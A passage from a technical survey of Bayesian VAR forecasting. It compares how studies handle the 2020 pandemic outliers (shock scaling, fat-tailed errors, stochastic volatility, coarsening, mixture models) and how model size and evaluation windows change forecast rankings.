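where $t^*$ is March 2020 and $j$ counts the months since then. Dividing both sides of the VAR by $s_t$ gives an ordinary VAR again, so the estimation stays simple. The division also reduces each month's weight in the sums of squares to $1/s_t^2$. With the estimates of about 17, 70 and 20, the weights are 1/289 for March, 1/4,900 for April and 1/400 for May. For the coefficients, this is almost the same as dropping the three months.

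The two treatments give forecast intervals of different widths. Lenza and Primiceri had data only up to May 2020, too early to estimate $\rho$, so they used a prior whose most likely value was 0.8. At that value, a factor of 20 in May 2020 falls to 16.2 in June, 5.0 in December and 2.3 in May 2021. They forecast consumption, employment and prices on the assumption that unemployment would follow the path that professional forecasters expected. The short-term consumption forecasts had very narrow intervals with the pandemic months dropped, and much wider intervals and a faster rebound with scaling.

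Schorfheide and Song tried the same scaling in their 11-variable model. The point forecasts were similar to those they got by dropping the pandemic months, but the intervals were unreasonably wide in hindsight because the estimated scaling factor decayed slowly. They regard dropping the months as a good simple choice when a more elaborate model is impractical.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Matching the survey's median doesn't show whether the model's uncertainty was right, and intervals that were too wide in 2021 may have been about right in June 2020. Hartwig found that the estimated factor decayed slowly in a model with 6 variables and almost at once in one with 20, so the complaint about wide intervals applies mainly to smaller models.

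Scaling also has drawbacks. The economist has to know when the turbulence began, and the same factor applies to every variable, so scaling discounts consumer prices for April 2020 as heavily as employment, even though prices were fairly calm. A future shock of another kind would need new factors.

### Fat tails and drifting volatility

Student-t errors remove the need to name the months. Hartwig gives every quarter its own multiplier, $\omega_t$, drawn independently of the others:

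$$u_t \sim N(0, \omega_t \Sigma), \qquad \omega_t \sim \text{Inverse-Gamma}(\nu/2, \nu/2).$$

Averaged over the possible multipliers, the shocks follow a Student-t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, and a lower $\nu$ means fatter tails. Unusually large errors in a quarter raise the estimated $\omega_t$, which gives that quarter less weight in the estimation. With data up to 2019, the most likely value of $\nu$ was around 10. With data up to early 2022, it fell to about 3.5 in the 6-variable model and 5 in the 20-variable model.

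Because the multipliers are independent, an extreme quarter does not make the next one more likely to be extreme. This suits a brief disruption but makes the intervals too narrow if turbulence lasts. All variables share the same multiplier, as in the scaling method.

Stochastic volatility makes the opposite assumption, that turbulence persists. In the common version,

$$u_t \sim N(0, e^{h_t} \Sigma), \qquad h_t = \phi h_{t-1} + e_t,$$

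and a single series $h_t$ raises or lowers all the variances together. In the variable-specific version used by Carriero and colleagues, the variance $v_{j,t}$ of each variable's shock follows its own random walk in logarithms, $\ln v_{j,t} = \ln v_{j,t-1} + e_{j,t}$. Both versions give turbulent periods less weight in estimation, at the cost of treating a spike as lasting.

Hartwig also combined the two assumptions and compared how well each model explained the data, using the log Bayes factor against normal errors. In the 6-variable model with his outlier-resistant prior, this measure rose from 11 with data up to 2019 to 228 with data up to early 2022 for Student-t errors, from 43 to 248 for common stochastic volatility, and from 45 to 257 for the combination. In the combined model, estimated volatility stayed almost flat through the pandemic and the fat-tailed errors accounted for the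 shock. This suggests 2020 was a rare event rather than a lasting rise in volatility.

### Occasional outliers and missing readings

Carriero and colleagues separate spikes from drift for each variable separately. In their outlier model, the standard deviation of variable $j$'s own shock is $o_{j,t}\sqrt{v_{j,t}}$, where $o_{j,t}$ is the factor described earlier, which lies between 2 and 20 in rare months and is otherwise 1. Each variable has its own outlier probability. Under their prior, an outlier occurs about once in four years. The estimated probability was 3.2 percent a month for real income, or about once in 31 months, and 0.3 percent for housing starts, or about once in 28 years. Their preferred version adds Student-t errors to capture smaller and more frequent spikes.

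Payroll growth shows what the outlier term does. Before the pandemic, every version estimated the monthly volatility of payroll shocks at below 10 annualised percentage points. With plain stochastic volatility, the estimate rose to nearly 60 in April 2020 and was still around 20 in the autumn, and the model treated each of these levels as lasting. In the preferred version, total volatility rose higher in April, to about 90, but the lasting part never exceeded about 12. Its forecast intervals in the following months were therefore much narrower than with plain stochastic volatility.

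The variable-specific models take more computing, and their results can depend on the order in which the economist lists the variables. Carriero and colleagues re-estimated the outlier model with 640 random orderings at each of four forecast origins and found only small differences.

They also tried treating extreme readings as missing. A simple rule flags any reading more than five times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the data) from the series' median. The model then replaces the flagged readings with values that are plausible given the rest of the data. Unlike the other treatments, this one changes the starting point of the forecast. In the earlier one-variable example, an unemployment gap of 10 points in April gave a forecast of 9.7 for May. If April is instead treated as missing, the March gap was 0.5 points and no other series helps fill in April, the forecast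 for May is 0.47.

The drawback is losing an accurate reading. Unemployment really was extremely high in April, and the May forecast should have reflected that. The rule also flagged payroll growth but not the unemployment rate, because the rate's level was not far enough from the median by this measure. So a fixed rule can treat two readings of the same event differently.

Carriero and colleagues compared all these versions by their joint one-month-ahead log score for 16 variables. The table gives each version's cumulative score relative to plain stochastic volatility, so a positive number means a better density forecast than that baseline.

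| Forecast origins | Constant variance | Extreme readings missing | Occasional outliers | Outliers and Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 to 1984 | −250 | 17 | 33 | 8 |
| 1985 to 2007 | −385 | −7 | −10 | −42 |
| 2008 to 2014 | −236 | −56 | 30 | 22 |
| March 2020 to February 2021 | −8,167 | −740 | 233 | 225 |
| July 2020 to February 2021 only | −618 | −66 | −1 | 3 |
| January 1975 to February 2021 | −9,200 | −783 | 335 | 244 |

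The constant-variance model forecast worse than the plain stochastic volatility model in every period, but forecasts made from March to June 2020 account for 82 percent of its total deficit. Those four months also account for about 70 percent of the outlier model's lead. In the calm years from 1985 to 2007, the plain stochastic volatility model was best.

The missing-data column supports the objection that ignoring extreme readings understates uncertainty. The version in that column lost 740 points over the pandemic year (about 950 according to the paper's text) and was still losing about 8 points a month after June 2020. This is indirect evidence about Schorfheide and Song's method, which keeps the actual readings at the start of the forecast.

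The outlier model without Student-t errors has the better log score, but Carriero and colleagues prefer the version with Student-t errors because it forecast slightly better at long horizons between 1975 and 2017. Over those years, its CRPS for real income two years ahead was 15 percent better than that of plain stochastic volatility, though the point forecasts were nearly the same. All of these comparisons use 16 variables, so they rank the treatments but don't compare small models with large ones.

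### Coarsening the likelihood

Huber and Marcellino's coarsening starts from the view that every model is somewhat wrong and that the economist doesn't know where. It raises the likelihood, the probability of the data given the coefficients, to a power below 1 before combining it with the prior:

$$\text{posterior} \propto \text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}^{\,\zeta_T}, \qquad \zeta_T = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + T},$$

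where $T$ is the number of months. The result is as uncertain as if the sample had only $\alpha T/(\alpha + T)$ months. With $\alpha = 100$ and the 558 usable months up to July 2021, that is 85 months, and it can never exceed 100 however long the data run. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the model becomes the standard one.

Coarsening protects against unknown errors but loses information if the model is right. Huber and Marcellino used simulated data to measure how well the model recovered the true responses to shocks. With $\alpha = 100$, its errors were 64 percent larger than the standard model's when the standard model was correct, and half as large when the shocks had fat tails.

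Coarsening reduces the weight of every month equally, so it does not single out April 2020. In the example from the discussion of re-estimated coefficients, 120 calm quarters imply a coefficient of 0.5, and then the predictor jumps to 20 and the outcome is −10. If ordinary shocks to the outcome have a standard deviation of 1, the treatments give the following estimates without a prior.

| Treatment | Weight of the extreme quarter relative to a calm one | Estimated coefficient |
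|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −0.27 |
| Drop the quarter | 0 | 0.50 |
| Scale its shock by 20 | 1/400 | 0.49 |
| Student-t errors, 5 degrees of freedom | about 1/61 | 0.45 |
| Coarsening, any $\alpha$ | 1 | −0.27 |

With the moderate prior $\lambda = 0.262$, coarsening at $\alpha = 100$ moves the estimate only from −0.26 to −0.25. Coarsening helps only by relying more on the prior. The effect can be larger in practice because Huber and Marcellino choose $\lambda$ again afterward. They note that a fixed $\alpha$ is a limitation, since a model may be more wrong in turbulent times than in calm ones.

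### Letting the data sort the months

Other models find the unusual months themselves. Huber and Koop (2023), in *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks*, split the shocks into two parts. One is a separate disturbance for each variable, whose volatility can drift. The other comes from a mixture of normal distributions:

$$\varepsilon_t \sim N(\mu_j, \Sigma_j) \quad \text{with probability } \eta_j, \qquad j = 1, 2, \dots$$

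The data determine how many distributions the mixture needs. Because each has its own mean and covariance matrix, the mixture can produce skewed shocks, fat tails or sudden changes in the correlations between variables. For seven quarterly US series from 1960 to early 2022, the estimated probability that the mixture has four distributions is 95 percent. One covers most ordinary quarters, another appears mainly in the early 1970s, around 1980 and in the financial crisis, and the other two appear only in the pandemic. This flexibility requires many parameters in a large model, because with 28 variables each covariance matrix has 406 separate elements.

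Huber and colleagues use regression trees, which separate the pandemic months from ordinary ones through the predictors. A tree sorts observations by yes-or-no questions about past values and forecasts the average outcome of each group. For German GDP growth, they fitted one tree to data up to the end of 2019 and another to data up to mid-2020. The second tree has a new question at the top, whether industrial production fell by more than about 17 percent in the previous month. The six monthly observations from the pandemic go down that branch, and the rest of the tree is unchanged. The extreme months therefore can't distort the estimates for ordinary ones. Their model adds up 250 simple trees of this kind. But a tree can't extrapolate, so its forecast for a deeper collapse would be the same as for the one in its data.

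### Six against twenty variables

Hartwig compared models with 6 and 20 variables under several of these treatments, with forecasts from the fourth quarter of 2019 to the fourth quarter of 2021. The table gives root mean squared errors under his outlier-resistant prior, in percentage points for unemployment and inflation and in percent for GDP. The last column gives the errors of a random walk.

| Target and horizon | Normal errors, 6 variables | Normal errors, 20 | Student-t, 6 | Student-t, 20 | Scaled shocks, 6 | Scaled shocks, 20 | Random walk |
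|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 1 quarter | 7.30 | 4.65 | 3.96 | 3.12 | 4.14 | 3.09 | 3.45 |
| GDP, 1 quarter | 9.36 | 6.15 | 5.67 | 4.34 | 6.43 | 4.07 | 3.87 |
| Consumer price inflation, 1 quarter | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Unemployment, 1 year | 35.28 | 2.64 | 6.58 | 2.76 | 7.80 | 3.73 | 3.91 |
| GDP, 1 year | 30.45 | 4.68 | 8.97 | 4.68 | 10.87 | 6.78 | 5.64 |
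| Consumer price inflation, 1 year | 6.12 | 1.96 | 3.74 | 2.12 | 2.98 | 1.56 | 4.00 |

The model with twenty variables forecast real activity better than the model with six under every treatment of the pandemic months. Hartwig compared them using five error assumptions and two priors, for six target variables at two horizons. The larger model had the smaller error in 113 of the 120 comparisons, and the other seven were all for inflation one quarter ahead.

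Treatment still changes the size of the gap. One quarter ahead, the 6-variable model's unemployment forecasts missed by 57 percent more than the 20-variable model's with normal errors, and by 27 percent more with Student-t errors. One year ahead, the untreated small model's forecasts were useless, with an error of 35 points, while the untreated large model did about as well as the treated one.

For short-term inflation, the ranking can depend on how the pandemic months are treated. With normal errors, the 6-variable model forecast consumer price inflation slightly better and core inflation clearly better (0.76 against 0.90). With Student-t errors, the 20-variable model was better for both. But when Hartwig switched to the standard prior calibration, the two models with Student-t errors were almost tied.

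There were only nine one-quarter-ahead forecasts, and a single event accounts for much of every model's error. The average unemployment rate rose by about 9.2 points in the second quarter of 2020. One miss of that size produces a root mean squared error of 3.1 even if the other eight forecasts are perfect. If every model missed that quarter by 9.2 points, the typical error in the other eight forecasts was about 7.0 points for the untreated small model and 3.7 for the untreated large one. With Student-t errors, it was about 2.7 for the small model and less than 1 for the large one, compared with 1.7 for the random walk. These figures are rough, since the models would not all have missed by the same amount. They suggest that the treated 20-variable model tracked the recovery well, an advantage not visible in the full averages.

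Hartwig calls this short evaluation suggestive evidence. At the one-year horizon, it rests on only six overlapping forecasts. He reports no log scores for the two model sizes, so his results do not show which had the better density forecasts.

### Coarsened models of 3, 6 and 15 variables

Huber and Marcellino's monthly models ranked the opposite way before coarsening. With the pandemic included, the 15-variable model forecast unemployment worse than the 3-variable one. The table shows how coarsening changed this for one-month-ahead forecasts from July 2001 to July 2021. The errors are mean absolute errors divided by the standard 15-variable model's, and the scores are average log scores minus that model's.

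| $\alpha$ | Error, 3 variables | Error, 6 | Error, 15 | Score, 3 variables | Score, 6 | Score, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | −4.45 | −2.82 | −6.51 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.66 | −0.82 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 2.32 | 1.83 | 0.51 |
| No coarsening | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.41 | 1.82 | 0 |

Coarsening both models restores the 15-variable model's pre-2020 lead in point forecasts of unemployment. At $\alpha = 25$, the coarsened 15-variable model had an error of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the coarsened 3-variable model and 0.86 for the standard one. The order of the coarsened models was the same for forecasts made up to 2019, with errors of 0.86 for the 15-variable model and 0.97 for the 3-variable model.

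The log scores did not follow the same pattern as the errors. The 15-variable model's best score was 0.51, at $\alpha = 500$, while the standard 3-variable model scored 2.41. Strong coarsening gave the smallest errors but by far the worst log scores. Since the centre of the forecasts improved, the lower scores must come from the width or shape of the densities, which gave the extreme months even less probability than before.

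Because an economist can't know the best $\alpha$ in advance, Huber and Marcellino suggest choosing it with a rule that balances the model's fit against the number of coefficients that matter. With this rule, the 15-variable model had an error of 0.72 and the 3-variable model 0.75, so the ranking by error does not depend on choosing $\alpha$ with hindsight. The 15-variable model scored −1.16 and the 3-variable model 0.82, so the small model also keeps its lead by score.

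The small model forecast the federal funds rate better both with and without special treatment of the pandemic months. At $\alpha = 25$ its one-month error was 0.23, compared with 0.51 for the 15-variable model. Strong coarsening pulls the forecast toward no change, which helped in the years when the rate was near zero.

### Flexible shocks with 4, 7 and 28 variables

Huber and Koop found that changing the treatment of the pandemic months can reverse the ranking. They forecast quarterly GDP growth, unemployment and inflation from 1977 to early 2022 with 4, 7 and 28 variables. The table shows results for unemployment one quarter ahead, relative to the 28-variable model with normal shocks and stochastic volatility. Lower squared errors and higher scores are better.

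| Shocks | Squared error, 4 variables | Squared error, 7 | Squared error, 28 | Score, 4 variables | Score, 7 | Score, 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, constant variance | 1.54 | 1.29 | 1.06 | −0.66 | −0.60 | −0.04 |
| Normal, stochastic volatility | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.00 | −0.13 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Mixture, constant variance | 1.01 | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Mixture, stochastic volatility | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.19 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

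The 28-variable model forecast unemployment best by both measures with normal shocks, but it had the largest errors and the lowest scores with the mixture. The small and medium models improved a lot with the flexible shocks, while the large one improved little or got worse.

The joint score for all three targets gives a similar result. With the mixture and stochastic volatility, models of all three sizes beat the benchmark over the whole period, and the 7-variable model was best both one quarter and one year ahead. The gains came mainly from the financial crisis and the pandemic. In calm periods, only the 4-variable model with flexible shocks beat the benchmark.

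Huber and Koop conjecture that a large model needs flexible shocks less because its extra predictors explain some of what looks like an extreme shock in a small model. Their simulations seem to support this, because the estimated number of distributions in the mixture fell as the number of variables rose. With fat-tailed shocks and constant variance, the estimate averaged 4.0 with 5 variables, 2.5 with 10 and 1.0 with 20.

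But the simulated shocks had fat tails at every size, so a single normal distribution was the wrong answer for 20 variables. The method may fail to detect fat tails when each additional distribution adds a large covariance matrix. Consistent with this, the mixture reduced errors in the coefficient estimates by 38 percent with 5 variables but by only 4 percent with 20. The 28-variable model's poor ranking may therefore reflect the difficulty of estimating the mixture in large models, and the sizes might have ranked differently under a simpler treatment, such as one common multiplier.

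### Why Hartwig's ranking differs from the monthly one

Even without special treatment of the pandemic months, Hartwig's larger model forecast the pandemic period better than his smaller one, whereas the smaller models did better among the unmodified monthly models of Huber and Marcellino and of Sznajderska and Haug. The studies differ in several ways, and none of them changes one feature at a time, but some of the possible explanations can be checked against results from other models.

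The smaller model has 6 variables in Hartwig's study and 3 in the others. Size alone doesn't explain the difference in rankings, because Huber and Marcellino also estimated a 6-variable model, and it beat their 15-variable model on unemployment with the pandemic included. The choice of variables may matter more. Activity series with extreme readings make up 4 of the 6 variables in Hartwig's small model but only 7 of the 20 in his large one. In Huber and Marcellino's 6-variable model, unemployment is the only activity series, and their larger model adds several more. This explanation fits both rankings, but nobody in these studies tested it by changing the variables while keeping the size fixed.

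The later start of the sample is a weak explanation for the larger model's win, because a late start is neither necessary nor sufficient for that result. Hartwig's data begin at the end of 1988. Sznajderska and Haug's begin even later, in 1990, but their 3-variable model still beat the 20-variable one during the pandemic. Huber and Koop's data begin in 1960, and with normal shocks, their largest model forecast unemployment best.

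Hartwig did test one part of the prior, the scale estimates. The 20-variable model had smaller errors for real activity whether he recalculated them in the standard way or in the outlier-resistant way. But he fixed the prior's overall tightness at its best pre-pandemic value, while Huber and Marcellino chose it again at every forecast date. Lenza and Primiceri found that untreated pandemic data can loosen the prior. This could harm a 15-variable model more than a 3-variable one, but whether it happened in the monthly models is conjecture.

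Quarterly data are the most promising of the four explanations. Huber and Koop also used quarterly data, and their normal-shock results rank the model sizes in the same order as Hartwig's, although their smallest model has only 4 variables and their prior and sample differ. Quarterly data may matter because they reduce the collapse and rebound to two observations, while monthly data spread them over several months, each a separate predictor.

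Frequency can't be the whole explanation either. The later monthly models of Huber, Marcellino and Scheckel did not break down at 27 variables, possibly because they have only 2 lags. A direct test would be to estimate the same small and large models on monthly and quarterly versions of the same series, with the same prior, and vary only the number of lags.

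## Choose the evaluation sample and date the break

A 15-variable model forecasts unemployment one month ahead slightly better than a 3-variable model if scoring stops in December 2019, but much worse if the same forecasts are scored through July 2021. The ranking also depends on when scoring starts and on the date the economist gives to the pandemic, or to a lasting break if she believes one occurred. Papers often cover these dates in half a sentence, although moving one of them by a month or two can reverse the ranking.

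### Nineteen months against eighteen years

Huber and Marcellino publish average scores per month for samples ending in December 2019 (222 months) and July 2021 (241 months). Multiplying each average by its number of months gives a total, and the difference between the two totals is the score for the pandemic months. The table splits the gap between their standard 3-variable and 15-variable models in this way, in log points. Positive numbers favour the small model, the opposite of the sign convention for $D_T$. Huber and Marcellino do not publish this split, and it is approximate because their averages are rounded to two decimals, which can move the middle column by about 2 points either way.

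| Target and horizon | July 2001 to December 2019 | January 2020 to July 2021 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 1 month | −9 | +590 | +581 |
| Unemployment, 3 months | −44 | +939 | +894 |
| Unemployment, 12 months | +100 | +35 | +135 |
| Inflation, 1 month | +16 | +4 | +19 |
| Inflation, 12 months | +78 | +9 | +87 |
| Federal funds rate, 1 month | +11 | +1 | +12 |
| Federal funds rate, 12 months | +69 | +6 | +75 |

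In one-month unemployment forecasts, the large model built up a lead of 9 log points over eighteen and a half years, then lost about 590 in 19 months. At its earlier gain of 0.04 a month, it would need about 1,200 years to catch up. Using the 288 months mentioned in the paper's text, the loss would be about 705. For inflation and the funds rate, the pandemic months have little effect, and the small model's lead comes almost entirely from before 2020.

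Over the 19 months, the large model's one-month unemployment score fell by about 1,730 log points and the small model's by about 1,140. Under a normal density, a single error of about 59 standard deviations would produce the first loss, and one of about 48 would produce the second, so April 2020 alone could account for both. If both models missed April's unemployment rate by the same amount, the small model's predicted standard deviation would need to be only 23 percent larger than the large model's to explain the whole 590-point difference.

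The average scores can't prove that April alone caused the drop. Under a normal density, three errors of 34 standard deviations would lower the log score as much as one of 59. Under a Student-t density with 550 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the exact density of a standard BVAR on this sample, an error of 59 standard deviations lowers it by only about 550 points. If the published scores are close to those from the exact density, other months must have contributed.

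The absolute errors suggest that the large model also did worse in months other than April. Its average one-month error was 0.08 points up to 2019 and 0.15 over the whole period, which implies a total error of about 18 points over the 19 months. The same calculation gives about 13 for the small model. April's jump in unemployment would have added about 10 points to each total, leaving about 8 points for the large model and 3 for the small one over the other 18 months. The totals are uncertain by about 2 points, but the 5-point difference between the models is less uncertain.

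These later misses probably lower the log score only slightly. One error of 59 standard deviations in 550 months multiplies the estimated standard deviation by about 2.7 if the coefficients absorb none of it, so every later forecast density is much wider. Leaving out April would then remove most of the gap in log scores but leave most of the gap in forecast errors.

The published plot of the running score is consistent with these sums. In Huber and Marcellino's separate panel for the months from January 2020, the smaller models overtake the larger ones on unemployment, and the 3-variable model without coarsening does best overall. For inflation, they describe changes over time as relatively small and often too small to affect the ranking.

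### Stop early, include everything, skip the worst months, or start late

An evaluation sample that ends in December 2019 shows how models perform in expansions and ordinary recessions. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) uses such a sample, January 1985 to December 2019, for its main results, which compare econometric models with models pretrained on large collections of time series. But a forecaster who chooses her model this way learns nothing about how it would perform in a shock like that of 2020.

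Including every month keeps that information but lets one event dominate the total. A longer window shrinks the event's effect on the average score but not on the sum. Huber and Koop scored 181 quarters, from 1977 to early 2022, and the average one-quarter unemployment score of their 28-variable model with normal shocks and stochastic volatility was still −2.66. That adds up to about −480, and a few quarters of 2020 probably account for most of it. For Huber and Marcellino's one-month unemployment scores, the start date also matters little as long as it falls before the collapse. Moving it from July 2001 to January 2020 changes the small model's lead from 581 to 590, but moving it from April to May 2020 could remove most of the lead.

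Leaving the worst months of the pandemic out of the evaluation doesn't remove them from the estimation sample or from the lagged values that later forecasts start from. The appendix of *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* evaluates forecasts over January 2020 to December 2022, excluding those made from March to June 2020. All the models still became less accurate and struggled to beat the benchmark, and the econometric models at times made large errors, mainly in the second half of 2020. The pretrained models had an advantage because their training data included the pandemic.

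The economist also has to decide whether to skip months by the date of the forecast or by the date of the outcome. The choice makes little difference at a one-month horizon. At twelve months, a rule that drops forecasts made from March to June 2020 keeps the one made in June 2019 for June 2020, which missed the collapse like all the others. A rule that drops outcomes in those months keeps the forecast made in April 2020 for April 2021, which started from a collapsed economy.

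Starting the evaluation sample late keeps the collapse out of the scores. Sznajderska and Haug started in May 2020, and their 20-variable model still had larger errors than their 3-variable one. This agrees with the errors that remain in Huber and Marcellino's 15-variable model when April is excluded, so the small models' advantage in point forecasts was more than luck in one month.

Shang, Wang and Woźniak (2026), in *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions*, started later still. They forecast ten quarterly US series, with data from 1959 to the third quarter of 2025 and a first forecast origin in the fourth quarter of 2020. All 19 of their models have ten variables, so the results can't rank model sizes, but they show how a late start changes the ranking of the treatments. One quarter ahead, a constant-variance model with normal errors had an average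 log score of −15.94, against −16.19 for a model from the same software package with Lenza and Primiceri's hand-dated pandemic volatility. A year ahead, the gap was wider, at −17.80 against −18.76.

The scaling that matters so much for a model forecasting through 2020 therefore brought no gain from 2021 on. Overly wide densities could explain part of this, but the scaled model's year-ahead point forecasts were also somewhat worse.

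Fat-tailed errors still helped in the same exercise. In another package, replacing normal errors with Student-t errors in a constant-variance model raised the one-quarter score from −17.13 to −15.37, even though no forecast in the evaluation had to predict the collapse. A likely reason is that the collapse was still in the estimation sample, and it distorts a model with normal errors more than one with Student-t errors.

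The scoring rule can matter as much as the window. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) studies a VAR in which the skewness of the shocks changes over time. From the first quarter of 2020 to the second quarter of 2021, the model's log score for US output, weighted toward both tails, was 4,530 points below that of a competitor with changing volatility but no such skewness. Its CRPS was only 7 percent worse. Compared with a restricted version of the same model, its log score was 1,108 points better but its CRPS was 4 percent worse, so the winner depends on the scoring rule. For the price deflator, none of the log-score gaps in those quarters exceeded 7 points.

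### Dates fixed by hand and dates estimated from the data

Economists also disagree about how long the pandemic lasted. Schorfheide and Song drop March to June 2020. The study of skewness ends the episode in mid-2021, and two studies from 2026 end it in December 2021. With an end date of June 2020, the whole inflation surge falls after the pandemic, while an end date of December 2021 puts the first year of the surge inside it.

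Dates fixed by hand are simple and other researchers can check them, but they rely on hindsight, since nobody in April 2020 knew when the turbulence would end. Sznajderska and Haug raise a deeper objection, taken from the econometrician James Hamilton. A model with a conventional break assumes the break cannot happen again, so its forecasts ignore that possibility.

Huber and Koop's mixture model identifies unusual quarters from the data by estimating how likely each quarter's shocks are to come from each of the model's four distributions. In calm periods one distribution has a probability near one, while early in the pandemic all four were about equally likely. Once the estimation sample contains such quarters, the model assigns some probability to similar ones in future, which answers Hamilton's objection. This does not help in forecasting the first extreme quarter.

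These estimated dates are less precise than they look. Huber and Koop plot yearly rolling averages of the probabilities, which blurs the start and end of each episode. They also estimate the distributions from the full sample, so these dates, too, rely on hindsight. Their model holds the coefficients on past values constant, so it can date a change in the shocks, but a change in the relations between variables could only show up as a series of unusual shocks.

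Another approach avoids choosing a stopping date in advance. *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models* (Chopin, Fulop and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that passes through the data once and computes the one-step-ahead density and the marginal likelihood after every month. They apply it to a 6-variable monthly model and use it to compare lag lengths as data arrive. An economist can then see when a ranking changed, not only that it differs between two windows she picked. Each update takes more computation as the sample grows.

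Discarding the data from before a break also favours small models, even before any forecasts are computed. Suppose a forecaster decides that the relations between the variables changed in March 2020 and drops all earlier data. By December 2025 she has 70 months, or 57 after setting aside 13 for lags. Those 57 months are just enough to estimate the 40 coefficients in each equation of a 3-variable model, but far too few for the 196 in each equation of a 15-variable model.

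### An early or a late start for the estimation sample

Huber and Marcellino's estimation sample starts in 1974, Sznajderska and Haug's in 1990, and Carriero and colleagues' in 1959. A longer calm period reduces the influence of an extreme observation, but that influence can remain large. In the earlier example without a prior, one extreme quarter after 120 calm quarters moved an estimated coefficient from 0.50 to −0.27. With 240 calm quarters, or 60 years, the estimate would still be −0.13.

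An early start also widens the predictive densities of a constant-variance model, because the turbulent 1970s and early 1980s raise its estimated shock variance. A 10-point miss on unemployment lowers the log score by about 2,220 log points if the predicted standard deviation is 0.15 points, and by 1,250 if it is 0.20. An early start can therefore reduce the April 2020 loss while making the densities too wide in calm years, and two studies with different starting dates can report very different scores for the same month.

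### Ordinary times, the financial crisis and the pandemic scored separately

In *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026) forecast 20 quarterly US series from 2000 to the third quarter of 2024. They score 2008–2009 and 2020–2021 separately and call the remaining quarters normal. Their benchmark is a 20-variable VAR with stochastic volatility. Their own models add three common factors, which roughly capture real activity, prices and financial conditions. The factors persist from quarter to quarter in one group of these models but not in the other. The table gives the percentage reduction in squared error relative to the benchmark for forecasts one quarter ahead, so negative numbers mean larger errors.

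| Variable | Persistent factors, normal | Persistent, 2008–09 | Persistent, 2020–21 | Non-persistent factors, normal | Non-persistent, 2008–09 | Non-persistent, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 7 | −16 | −12 | −8 | −122 | 6 |
| Unemployment | −11 | −7 | −15 | −11 | −94 | −14 |
| Consumer spending prices | −7 | 6 | 31 | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| Federal funds rate | −32 | 57 | 46 | −48 | 49 | 58 |
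| Variables improved, out of 20 | 15 | 15 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 13 |

Persistent factors improved on the benchmark for 15 of the 20 variables in both normal times and the financial crisis, but for only nine in the pandemic. Non-persistent factors had their best results in the pandemic. A plausible reason is that the 2008 slump lasted several quarters, so a persistent factor could carry it forward, while the 2020 collapse reversed within one quarter. Hiraki and colleagues suggest that a sudden structural break may have occurred. The change in the factors' relative performance is weak evidence for a break, because a large outlier could have produced it without changing any coefficient.

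Two years can also be too long an evaluation window. For the price series, models with non-persistent factors forecast better early in the pandemic, but those with persistent factors overtook them during 2021. A single accuracy figure for 2020 and 2021 averages over that change.

The "normal" period has 83 quarters, and only 11 of them come after 2021. If the ranking had changed for good in 2020, the average would barely reflect it. Every model in this comparison also has 20 variables, so the study shows how a ranking can depend on the period but doesn't compare small models with large ones.

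### Did the old order return after 2021?

The closest evidence comes from inflation forecasts. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) forecasts US consumer price inflation from its own last four values and 120 other monthly series, using single-equation regressions rather than full VARs. It tests five estimation methods that set many coefficients to exactly zero, with separate results for 1990 to 2019, 2020 to 2021 and 2022 to 2025. The table gives each method's root mean squared error one month ahead, relative to that of a forecast from inflation's last value alone.

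| Method | 1990–2019 | 2020–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken adaptive ridge | 0.86 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Adaptive lasso, starting from ridge estimates | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Adaptive lasso, starting from lasso estimates | 0.91 | 1.29 | 0.87 |
| Lasso | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| SCAD | 0.92 | 1.22 | 0.91 |

Here the methods regained their lead over the benchmark after the pandemic. All five beat it by 6 to 14 percent before 2020, four did worse than it during the pandemic, and all five beat it again afterwards, by 7 to 13 percent. By mean absolute error, all five beat the benchmark even in 2020 and 2021, so a few large errors caused the reversal. The best method changed from broken adaptive ridge before the pandemic to a version of the adaptive lasso after it.

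Longer horizons are less informative. Three months ahead, all five methods have the same ratio to two decimals within each period (0.97, 1.05 and 0.95), probably because they discarded nearly all the predictors. If so, the comparison is between two small models. Six months ahead, all five were 5 percent better than the benchmark before 2020 and 4 percent worse after 2021.

The estimation window could have influenced these results. From 2001 the study uses a rolling window of 492 months. For the first forecasts of 2022, that window reaches back only to about 1981, so it includes April 2020 but not the inflation of the 1970s, the closest earlier example of a surge like the one in 2022.

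Thai results are similar at short horizons. *Forecasting in small open emerging economies* (2025) scores inflation forecasts before 2019, in 2020 and 2021, and from 2022 to 2024. The model that led one month ahead kept its advantage in the last period, and the study links that model's success to a small set of global and regional forces behind Thai inflation. At longer horizons, Bayesian regressions on many predictors did best. In *Forecasting Thai inflation from univariate Bayesian regression perspective* (2025), large models kept low errors one period ahead during the pandemic, but twelve periods ahead the error with one of the better shrinkage priors was 4.17 times that of a simple autoregression.

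The question is still open for output and unemployment. The later study by Huber, Marcellino and Scheckel runs to December 2023, but it reports one average for all the years since 2000. None of these studies compares the forecast accuracy of a 3-variable VAR with that of a VAR with 15 or more variables for the years after 2021 alone.

### A table to fill in

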